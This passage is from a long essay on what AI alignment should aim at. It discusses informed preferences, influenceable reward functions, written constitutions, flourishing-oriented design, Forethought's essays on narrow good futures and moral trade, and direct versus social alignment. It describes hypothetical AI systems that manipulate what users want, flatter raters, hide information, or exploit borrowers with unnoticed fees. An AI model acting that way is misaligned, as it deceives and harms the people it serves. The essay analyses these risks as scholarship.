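Defenders of preferences can reply that an AI should serve people's informed preferences rather than whatever they click on. Some economists disregard choices people made in conditions such as addiction. Others remove known biases, or ask people which of their preferences they would rather not have. For the novelist, the relevant preference might be the one she would express a year later, after ten agents had rejected the manuscript, when she would probably wish somebody had told her about the opening.

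This answers much of the critique well. It needs only her own wants to explain why flattery fails her, so nobody else has to decide what a good life is for her. It also weakens the complaint about reasons. A sufficiently detailed ranking would put "running, with weekends at home" above "running, with weekends away", and an AI with this ranking would not need to know why she prefers the first.

Edelman and colleagues reply that such a ranking would be impractically large. Researchers can ask about only a few of the infinitely many comparisons, and to choose well they need to know what they are looking for. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, they would ask about promises that become hard to keep, but they would only think of this if they already understood integrity. The corrections raise the same difficulty, because preferences alone do not determine how much information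 is enough or which conditions make a choice unreliable. Corrections also only rule choices out, so they can discard the choices an addict makes but cannot show what he would value instead.

These points show that a theory of informed preferences needs judgements from outside it, but a defender can accept that and still think informed preferences are the right target, since any alternative will need such judgements too. The critique is much stronger against companies that train on immediate ratings without correcting them.

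Correcting a person's preferences also works better when they are uninformed than when they change. The novelist's later self knows something that her present self does not. But suppose she practises an unfamiliar kind of music for years until she loves it, or takes up a new way of life. Her new preferences differ from her old ones without being better informed, so an AI cannot decide which to serve by asking what she would want if she knew more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore call informed preferences a partial solution.

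### When an AI changes what people want

The difficulty is worse if the AI itself causes the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat vegetables. It therefore soothes them, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She endorses this result, though it would have horrified her earlier self.

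Carroll and colleagues make this precise by extending the standard mathematical model of an AI that acts over several steps. The standard model uses one fixed reward function to score every action. In their model, the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does, so the designer must choose which of the person's reward functions to use for scoring.

Their main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores each showing at -100, but would score each one at +100 once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Leaving him alone scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories five times gives these totals:

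| Whose preferences score the five showings | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | -500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | -100 + 4 × 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 500 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him whenever there are more than two steps, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. If only his final opinion counts, the AI will convert him even when there is a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots resembles this last case, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. A chatbot can score well by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

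Using Bob's original preferences avoids this but creates other problems. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him that way, and if he later changes his mind by himself, it will steer him back to his old views. People can also dislike the result of satisfying their original preferences. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI encourages him until he becomes one, and he then finds that he hates it.

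Making the AI plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. It leaves less time for slow manipulation, but clickbait works in one step, and an AI that looks only one step ahead ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find that each either allows bad influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious requires that every version of the person would rate the AI's behaviour at least as highly as having no AI, so in Bob's case the AI would do nothing.

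Bob's numbers are invented, so the example shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are. The main lesson I draw from it is that the numbers settle very little.

If the example involved a running club that Bob dreads at first and later loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the table would be the same, but many people would approve of the AI's influence. To tell the two cases apart, an AI needs to know something about why Bob changed his mind.

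*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about conversation in general. If people form their preferences partly while talking to an AI, a high satisfaction score could mean that the AI respected what they wanted or that it taught them to want what it offered. Großmann calls the wider effect, in which deploying an AI changes the values by which people later judge it, "performative target shift". For example, people who use AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act independently. Keeping the target fixed carries the opposite risk. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that widely used systems trained on past values could keep reinforcing them and slow moral change. A company therefore can't make "what people want" a stable target by measuring it more accurately or more often.

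Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. Parents, teachers and friends influence what people want all the time, and they often do it acceptably without a theory of which self has authority.

### Values as text and as structure

Instead of relying on preferences, companies can write down what they want. Many now train chatbots on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Edelman and colleagues object that plain text leaves too much open. Suppose a constitution tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. The chatbot could supply the answers to help the student pass, refuse to help the student learn, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three could be called helpful. Unless something specifies how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty, the chatbot relies on patterns in its training data and may decide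 differently next time.

When an AI guided by written principles gets something wrong, engineers cannot easily tell whether it misread one principle or combined two badly. They might add "but be safe" and find that it now refuses to give any medical advice. If the public helps write the principles, some people will contribute slogans such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered position or only loyalty to a side.

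The objection is strongest against short lists and weaker against texts that include reasons, as some now do. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the constitution that Anthropic issued for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 as about eighty pages long and based more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. A document like that could explain why doing a student's exam is a poor way to help. But it still gives engineers no way to verify that the chatbot follows the explanation, so that part of the objection remains.

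Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, structured representations of what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They compare these models to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say. A thick model might require that a value be part of living well and more than a means to something else, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". It might also require an account of when one value improves on another.

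*Full-Stack Alignment* uses Moral Graph Elicitation as its main example, a procedure that Oliver Klingefjord, a co-author of the paper, developed with other researchers. The example concerns how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A preference survey would divide people by whether they want the chatbot to recommend keeping the baby. Asking people for written principles would produce the answers "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

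In this procedure, a chatbot interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Some people first wanted the response to tell her not to do it because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they said they would look for ways for her to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience and to connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The procedure records these considerations as their values. Participants then compare pairs of values and judge whether someone in this situation would become wiser by moving from one to the other. Their judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

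The 89% is an impressive level of agreement about abortion, but it is not evidence that the girl would get better advice. People can think a process fair when its result is mistaken, and the procedure stops before anyone uses the winning values to write a reply. The interviews may also change the values they are supposed to record. Someone who sincerely believes that scripture settles the matter could complain that a chatbot had talked him into something vaguer, which is the problem of Bob again. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They want firms, markets and governments, as well as AI systems, to use such models, because a company that understood its users' values could still have reasons to ignore them.

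### Aiming at flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues say that, with safety training, chatbots have gone from refusing almost no harmful requests to refusing more than 97% of them, which they regard as a real achievement. But a chatbot can refuse every harmful request and still leave its users no better off. It could praise the novelist's chapter without breaking any safety rule. The researchers compare AI research to psychology, which focused on mental illness for most of the twentieth century before some psychologists began to study what makes lives go well. They think preference training does not solve the problem, because people may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding.

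Avoiding harm also relies on values that companies seldom state. A chatbot that refuses to help build a bomb may agree to help make a factory farm more efficient, although many people think factory farming is seriously wrong. Aiming at flourishing would at least make such choices explicit.

Their proposals cover every stage of training. They would add more examples of people treating each other well and more ethical writing from different cultures to the text a model first learns from, as well as removing toxic material. Later training would include conversations that last for months, so that a chatbot could learn when to disagree and when to step back. Its memory would distinguish a user's passing impulses from long-term projects. If the novelist had said in March that she wanted to become a better writer, the chatbot could take that into account when she asked for reassurance in June.

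Another proposal is to score qualities such as honesty and warmth separately. Suppose the flattering answer scores 0.9 for warmth and 0.2 for honesty, while the frank one scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.55. If warmth gets more than about 58% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher. Separate scores make this trade-off visible, unlike a single rating, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

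Laukkonen and colleagues divide evaluation into tests of the AI and measurements of its users. MoReBench, one of the tests they discuss, uses experts' marking schemes to assess how a model reasons about moral problems under five ethical frameworks. This is better than checking whether it reaches an approved answer, but a model can reason well in a test and still flatter a customer. Measuring users tests for flourishing more directly. Researchers would follow people over time and check whether they became more capable and less lonely, or came to depend on the chatbot. For the novelist, a good result would be writing a better next chapter and needing less help with it.

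Studies like that are slow, so Laukkonen and colleagues also want quick measures that predict long-term results, such as whether users feel more autonomous and competent after a conversation. A company that trained on those feelings could easily recreate the original problem, because flattery makes people feel competent. It is safer to use such measures to check the results of training than to train on them. Most of these ideas are still proposals, and trials are needed to find out whether chatbots improve people's wellbeing.

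### Who authorises the guidance

The main objection to designing AI for flourishing is that it is paternalistic. A company that aims at its customers' flourishing needs some idea of what flourishing is, and it may impose that idea on people who disagree. Someone may want a cheerful chatbot that tells her that her novel is wonderful, and may resent one that tries to improve her character. The danger grows with the number of users, since one company's view of a good life could shape millions of conversations without most people noticing.

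Laukkonen and colleagues reply that users can authorise the guidance themselves, as the man who asked for help keeping regular hours did, and that others can choose a chatbot that just follows instructions. They compare such guidance to advice from a doctor or lawyer, whose judgement clients want even though the clients make the final choice.

The reply works well when someone has a clear aim and still endorses it, but less so for Alice, who authorised her assistant to refuse her and then withdrew the authorisation. If the assistant orders the fast food, her earlier consent achieved nothing, but if it refuses, it overrules a competent adult. Her consent does not settle whether her earlier or later decision should prevail. As a practical compromise, she could decide in advance how she can change her mind, perhaps with a day's delay, though her later self may object to that too.

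Consent is also weaker evidence when an AI has helped to produce it. After months of conversation, a user may authorise guidance towards an aim that the chatbot suggested. Many others will never open the settings, so they will get the company's default. Even a deliberate choice may be vague. If someone agrees to "support my wellbeing" without choosing a particular view of wellbeing, the chatbot has to supply one. The comparison with doctors is least convincing here, because doctors answer to professional bodies and courts for what they do with a patient's trust. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open who should be accountable if an AI that aims at flourishing fails, when it may resist what a user asks for, and who is entitled to define flourishing. They favour many centres of oversight rather than one.

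Defenders of preferences can also point out that someone who authorises guidance is expressing a preference about which of her other preferences an AI should serve. If her consent makes the guidance legitimate, its legitimacy still depends on what she prefers. This narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides can agree that the novelist should get frank criticism if she wants to improve. They disagree about someone who, fully informed and free from pressure, wants only to hear that her work is wonderful. This is the older dispute between desire theories and objective-list theories of well-being.

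## The view that human values, faithfully served, could still miss most of what is good

Suppose an AI understood what people care about and why, and served those values faithfully. Most people eat meat, so the AI would probably help farmers produce it more cheaply, perhaps by packing chickens closer together. This would please customers, but the chickens would have no say in it. People who hold the third view worry that a whole civilisation could grow richer and happier in this way while missing most of the good it could have achieved.

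The main argument for this view comes from *No Easy Eutopia* by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), two researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value open to humanity. They call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best future people could realistically reach, and a "eutopia" if it achieves at least 90%.

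These percentages are defined by gambles, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. This makes the claim stronger than it first sounds, because if some wonderful future is worth less than 0.5, we should hope for the coin toss rather than that future. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive. They add that someone could think the coin toss better and still think it wrong to take that risk on everyone else's behalf.

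### Catastrophes that people do not notice

Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims, and that they came from people's moral beliefs more than from a lack of resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the same is true today, and that people with very different moral views should agree. Someone who believes abortion is killing will see more than 70 million abortions a year as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks distant strangers matter as much as neighbours will see a catastrophe in the millions of children who die every year from easily preventable diseases. Many religious people think most of the world follows the wrong faith. These people cannot all be right, but hardly any of them can regard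 the present world as close to ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill's leading example is farming, which makes tens of billions of animals a year live in misery. They think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare over the past few centuries. Nobody knows whether it does, because nobody knows how much a chicken can suffer or how much that suffering matters.

An optimist can accept all this and expect wealth and technology to fix these problems. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Many people would say that nothing important is missing from this future.

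A society that faithfully served human values could still treat digital minds badly. These are AI systems or simulated people with their own experiences, if such things are possible, and they might come to greatly outnumber humans. In the common-sense utopia they hardly suffer, but people may still own them, switch them off when a job is done, and give them far worse lives than they could have had. If owning a being with moral status is wrong, or if its death is bad, this society does something terrible on a huge scale, and its human citizens have no reason to notice. Giving digital minds full rights might not be safe either. If they could vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon control most decisions, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might regard that as the loss of nearly everything.

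Other choices carry similar risks. A society might have too few people, if it is good to create more happy lives, or too many, if what matters is how good each life is. It might fill its settlements with beings in constant bliss who have no friends and know nothing, which hedonists would consider splendid and objective-list theorists would consider nearly worthless. It might ban some experience that turns out to be among the best there are, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. In many of these cases, no cautious option is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

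### Value as a product of factors

One mistake can remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as happiness, freedom, diversity, the number of lives and the treatment of digital minds, and a society scores 70% on each. Multiplying the scores gives a total of about 17%, whereas averaging them would give 70%. To reach a total of 50%, the society would need about 87% on every factor. A society that scored 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth would have a total of 10%.

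Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person's life. Someone with good friends, enough money and work they enjoy, but severe depression, may be only one problem away from an excellent life and yet be no better off than most people.

In another version of the model, each of five factors takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Even the best futures anyone could hope for would therefore be well short of perfect, so it is fairer to compare other futures with 0.48 than with 1. On that comparison, the society with five scores of 70% achieves about 35% of what was feasible, which is much better than 17% but still not mostly great.

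The random version also assumes that the factors are independent, which makes good futures rarer. A society that thought carefully about digital minds would probably think carefully about population too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average score would rise from 1/32 to 1/6. Some factors may also add instead of multiplying. Neglecting one of them would then lower the total much less, as with safety and liberty in Yudkowsky's argument. The model explains how a single flaw could ruin a good future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill need a different argument to show that value behaves like this.

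### Which theories make the target narrow

That argument covers theories of value one kind at a time. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a theory "fussy" if few likely futures come close to the best one, and "easygoing" if many do.

Total utilitarianism, on which the value of the world is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is very fussy. On this view, a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Using all the galaxies would not be enough either, because some ways of using matter and energy probably produce far more wellbeing than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a survey in which over half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's ratings of remembered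 feelings are weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but the best experiences are plausibly much better than ordinary ones.

A limit to how good things can get would make a common-sense utopia nearly as good as possible in fewer cases than one might expect. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's part is probably tiny, because there may be countless other civilisations. Humanity would then barely change how close the total is to the limit, so in practice each extra galaxy of happy people would still add about as much as the last.

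The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose one unit is a pleasant civilisation around one star, and x units are worth x / (1 + x). One star is then worth 0.5, and the 10²² stars within reach are together worth almost 1. Suppose people settle all of them but use one star's worth of resources for something as bad as the pleasant civilisation is good. If the formula is applied to goods and bads separately, the total is just under 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the future is not mostly great, even though only one part in 10²² went wrong. If the bads are subtracted before the formula is applied, almost 10²² units of good remain and the total is still almost 1.

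| How value works | What a mostly-great future needs |
|---|---|
| No upper limit | Nearly all reachable galaxies, put to nearly the best use |
| A limit for the whole universe | Much the same in practice |
| A low limit on what humanity adds, with goods and bads counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| A low limit on what humanity adds, with bads subtracted first | A modest surplus of good over bad |

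The argument applies to every theory in the table except the last, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think has serious problems. According to this theory, if a universe's joys and horrors cancelled exactly, making it no better than extinction, adding one pleasant civilisation around one star would make it mostly great. The theory may also favour extinction. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

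These are good objections to a formula, but many people who would be content with the common-sense utopia don't hold one. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only theories that can rank every pair of futures and assign each future a number. Some philosophers think that many futures cannot be compared, or doubt that anything can be good without being good for someone in particular. The argument does not show that these views are wrong, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they have mostly set them aside.

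Someone unsure which theory is right could average across them. Suppose they give a third of their confidence to each of three theories, which value the common-sense utopia at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this calculation because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The calculation implies that theories that set no limit on value should then have lost almost all their influence, because there was more to gain. Other methods give those theories more weight, but Moorhouse and MacAskill call the subject thorny and do not claim to have settled it. Someone who prefers the simple average has a respectable reason to think that a wider range of futures would be mostly great.

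### Whether people would come to agree

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the same two researchers, considers whether people would similarly aim at the best future. They would have to agree on the correct moral view and care enough to act on it. Enough people would have to want what is best, whatever it turns out to be, and wanting to do good doesn't guarantee this. Alice, for example, may work hard against poverty because she thinks that is best, but carry on in the same way after learning that something else matters more.

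One reason for optimism is that nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom. Forethought replies that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people will want them even if their ultimate aims differ. A hedonist and someone who wants people's preferences satisfied can both support a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the hedonist may want to redesign minds for bliss, while the other person may think those minds have hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

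People also have reasons to conform. In 1890 the Mormon Church, under heavy pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so any similarity in their views now tells us little about how similar their views would be after much more reflection.

A second reason for optimism is moral progress. Over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and improved the position of women. But we judge this history by modern values, so we should expect it to seem to lead towards them. The trend may also have causes that will not last. For example, liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, and they may not suit an economy in which human labour is worth nothing. Some changes look like steps backwards, at least to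 a total utilitarian. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Farmed animals also show why moral progress may stop before it is complete. Many oppressed groups won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might be able to speak, but their makers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy serving. If serving is still bad for them, people won't get the usual warning that something is wrong. People have sometimes campaigned successfully for animals, so reform is possible when a group can't protest for itself, but it then lacks what may have been the strongest force behind earlier reforms.

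Forethought argues against convergence in two cases, one where objective moral truths exist and one where they don't. Suppose they exist, as moral realists believe. The truth may be very strange, because nothing guarantees that it suits human tastes. It might require people to give up most of their wealth to create minds quite unlike their own. If believing a moral claim always motivates people to act on it, those who suspect what the argument will conclude may refuse to hear it. If belief doesn't always motivate, they may accept the conclusion and do nothing, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity but don't.

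Now suppose there are no objective moral truths, and that the right values for each person are that person's idealised values. These are more likely to motivate people, because they come from what each person already cares about. But nothing makes people's idealised values converge. People start with different intuitions and have different ideas about how to reflect, such as how far to trust a neat theory over a strong feeling. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain produce them with the fewest resources, before they wanted the same thing.

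Superintelligent advisers would help with factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but they could not make people want their advice. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, but seldom whether those aims are wrong. Similarly, someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after a million years of reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

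The realist half of this argument does more to show that convergence is uncertain than that it is unlikely. People sometimes act on moral conclusions that require them to give something up, as vegetarians who like meat do. The antirealist half depends on the target being narrow. If people agreed about nearly everything except the exact kind of happiness to promote, the remaining disagreement would ruin the future on a fussy theory, but on an easygoing one they would already agree enough.

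### Whether humans would trust one another's values

Yudkowsky argued that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless future. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why the same argument would not apply to other people. The argument relies on the idea that two similar goals lead to similar results in ordinary cases but different results when someone pursues them to the extreme. This idea, sometimes called "extremal Goodhart", is not specific to machines.

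Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living in experience machines, both of which Yudkowsky gives as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends would still approve after reflection, then by his standard their values are as dangerous as an AI's would be. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness also agree about most practical questions with those who want only to minimise suffering, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Human minds are also a tangle of impulses that people sort out in unpredictable ways, and Soares gives this kind of process as one reason to expect AI systems to end up with the wrong goals.

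One can reply that humans share bodies, genes and cultures, which might make their values similar enough. Carlsmith agrees that it might, but he calls this a convenient factual claim that nobody has properly defended. Without it, the argument leads to the absurd conclusion that you can trust only yourself with the future, because everyone else's values differ a little from yours. It also implies that you should take power right away, before a book or a love affair changes your own values.

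Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he thinks many people would use absolute power far better than an AI that cared about nothing of value. He concludes that we have been relying too much on values. People have never had identical goals, and they live together partly because nobody can reorganise the universe alone. Much of what we call the alignment problem is therefore a problem about the balance of power. But he warns that balance is not enough, because a world of many AI systems that all cared nothing for people could be peaceful and still have no place for us, so those who care about good things also need enough power to protect them.

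A reader of the essay objected to part of this reasoning, arguing that it isn't always bad for you when the world gains powerful beings with different values. Population growth adds such beings, yet it seems better to live among eight billion people than among 800 million, even though your share of power is smaller. The reader granted that the details matter, and that AI systems could be very bad if they were warlike or united against humans. Still, the example shows that losing relative power can be worthwhile when the others are useful to you and leave you alone.

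### Values that evolution gave us

If people did converge, shared biases might be the reason. Natural selection shaped human feelings about fairness, family and outsiders by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to have surviving children. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines whether this gives us a reason not to align AI with our values.

If you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief, you no longer have any reason to hold it, though it might still be true. An evolutionary debunking argument applies the same reasoning to moral beliefs. It concludes that they are unjustified, on the grounds that evolution produced them and does not track moral truth.

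In its most ambitious form, the argument applies to all our values and leaves nothing to align AI with. Telling the AI to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because our judgement that this is a good instruction is also a product of evolution. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. When an argument would overturn so many of our beliefs at once, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than the beliefs.

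Narrower versions, such as some about animals and digital minds, are more convincing. People may favour their own species for the same reason they favour their own tribe, because cooperating with the group helped their ancestors survive. If humans turn out to be biased against digital minds, it may be because their ancestors had none to cooperate with. Neither explanation has anything to do with whether chickens or digital minds matter. An AI that faithfully learned human values would learn these biases too. But the same reasoning could discredit love for one's friends and family, which also helped our ancestors survive, so it needs careful limits. It can weaken our confidence that animals matter little, but we still need other reasons to conclude that they matter a lot.

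Antirealists can partly avoid the problem, because if moral truth depends on people's attitudes, it is less worrying that evolution shaped those attitudes. But a value's origin still matters for people who would drop the value on learning where it came from.

If the argument is wrong, it could also do harm by persuading an AI to abandon values that its designers had successfully taught it. An AI trained to accept all such arguments would end up with hardly any values, but one trained to ignore them all would keep our biases. Dale and Saad think it is safer for an AI to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. They propose a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, in which nothing happens without broad agreement. They hope that if an argument persuades the utilitarian member to do something terrible, it will fail to persuade the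 others. This would protect people from sudden disasters but do less for the chickens, because a parliament that seldom acts will usually leave existing practices alone.

### Moral trade

Forethought's main hope is that people will not need to agree. Suppose most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill the universe with happiness. The majority could have the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get almost everything it wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians would lose only one galaxy in 20 billion.

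This is an example of moral trade, in which people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. On a smaller scale, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Digital minds might benefit in the same way. If most people do not care how digital minds fare but would give up little by treating them well, the few who do care could pay the rest to do so, without having to win the moral argument. Superintelligent AI could make such deals easier by finding them and enforcing contracts that nobody would trust today.

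Trade works best when people want different things. Someone devoted to one god can trade more profitably with an environmentalist than with someone devoted to a different god, because the two believers compete for the same hours of worship. Sometimes one use of resources can serve both sides. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

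Trade works much less well if the correct moral view is one on which every extra galaxy counts as much as the last, and other groups also want as many galaxies as they can get. There may then be no concession that a group can make with little loss to itself. If people with the correct view hold 1% of the resources, they may achieve only about 1% of the possible value, so the outcome depends heavily on their share before trading begins. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the population as a whole, but this helps only if there are enough altruists in the population. People with the correct view could also have no share at all if a few people hold all the power.

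Threats could undo all of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. If he refuses, the animals may suffer, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, he is worse off than if Alice were not there. Chickens and digital minds would make effective hostages, because hurting them takes few resources and some people would give up a great deal to prevent it. Technology that makes promises binding might also make threats binding.

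Even a few threats, if carried out, could do great damage. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series to which both essays belong, estimates very roughly that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods. Suppose 90% of all resources go to good things and 10% to carrying out threats. At a weight of four, the total is 90 − 40 = 50, out of a possible 100. At a weight of ten, it is 90 − 100 = −10, which is worse than extinction. Forethought admits that it has not studied threats in much depth and is unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that prevented them. This is a large gap in the case for optimism, which rests mainly on trade.

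### What the estimates mean

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guessed that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then settled on 5% to 10% after more analysis. Soares expressed near-certainty, but about a different question. He assumed that people had successfully aimed a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, while MacAskill assumes only that humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction or an AI takeover.

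MacAskill uses figures like these to compare ensuring survival with improving the futures in which we survive. If there is an 80% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, and the surviving future would achieve 10% of its potential, the expected value is 8%. Removing the risk entirely would raise this to 10%, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%. The second gain is 36 times the first. But nobody knows how to make the future ideal, and MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his argument. He concludes only that the two goals are in the same range of priority.

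The estimates are guesses, and it is hard to see how anyone could check them. The best feasible future is supposed to be better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, as judged by someone much better informed than we are. A discovery about physics or minds could make that future a million times better. Every other future would then score a millionth of what it did before, even though nobody's life in those other futures had changed.

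In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answered readers' questions, Fin Moorhouse conceded that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value could still be wildly better than the present, and that all its joy, freedom and discovery would be real. A percentage of the maximum measures how much better things could have been, but most people who ask whether AI will help humanity flourish want to know whether lives will be good. Lives could be very good even in a future that falls far short of the maximum.

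Another reader complained that the series assumes the future will be good on balance. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and did not think them very unlikely. That choice is reasonable, but it limits what the essay can recommend, because someone who gives extra weight to suffering may care more about preventing the worst futures than about improving the good ones.

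The most practical objection in the thread came from a reader who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism and accepts that the target is narrow. If society is a ship looking for a distant island, Moorhouse and MacAskill's arguments suggest that it will probably miss. The reader would rather improve the ship by reforming institutions so that society reliably gets better, even if it never reaches the best outcome. Aiming for the island and missing could leave people worse off than steady improvement would.

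MacAskill's view is closer to this than the ship metaphor suggests. He thinks committing now to a particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake. He instead wants what he calls "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of disaster is low, many moral views can flourish, and society can still steer towards whatever turns out to be best.

The two approaches differ when an improvement would be hard to reverse. A treaty might, for example, end factory farming everywhere but, to win enough votes, permanently class digital minds as property. The reader who wants reliable improvement has a strong reason to support it, because billions of animals would benefit immediately. MacAskill has a strong reason to hold out for a treaty that later generations could change, even though the animals would keep suffering during the negotiations.

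## The view that institutions decide what aligned AI does to society

Governments would negotiate that treaty, and any AI that helped them would probably argue for whatever its own government wanted. People who hold the fourth view think institutions determine most outcomes in this way. Even when an AI does exactly what its operator asks, the effect on everyone else depends on who the operator is and on what firms, markets and states reward operators for doing.

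Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever that does to anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, though in practice these may be different people. They complain that researchers often say AI should do what "we" want without saying who "we" are.

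### Whose gains and losses count

Suppose a bank's AI finds a way to sell loans with fees that borrowers will not notice. The bank gains 10 and the borrowers lose 15. A directly aligned AI sells the loans because it does not count the borrowers' losses. A socially aligned AI counts both, gets a total of −5, and does not sell them. If the borrowers lost only 6, the total would be +4, and the same AI would sell the loans.

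Adding up gains and losses is one way to judge what is good for society. Another is to judge by how well the worst-off person does, a rule economists name after the philosopher John Rawls. If the borrowers are poorer than the bank's shareholders, an AI that followed this rule would refuse even when the borrowers lost only 6.

The borrowers' loss is an externality, an effect on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it. Korinek and Balwit also count surveillance, unfair discrimination and the fall in wages when AI displaces workers. Some externalities are good, as when a tool for scientists leads to discoveries that benefit people who never paid for the tool. So a socially aligned AI can still have side effects. A system that displaced some workers could be worth having if it created enough value elsewhere.

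The same software can fail in either way, so inspecting the software alone would not show which failure had occurred. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system to maximise engagement on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If he never wanted that, direct alignment has failed. If he knows about the polarisation and leaves the system running, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

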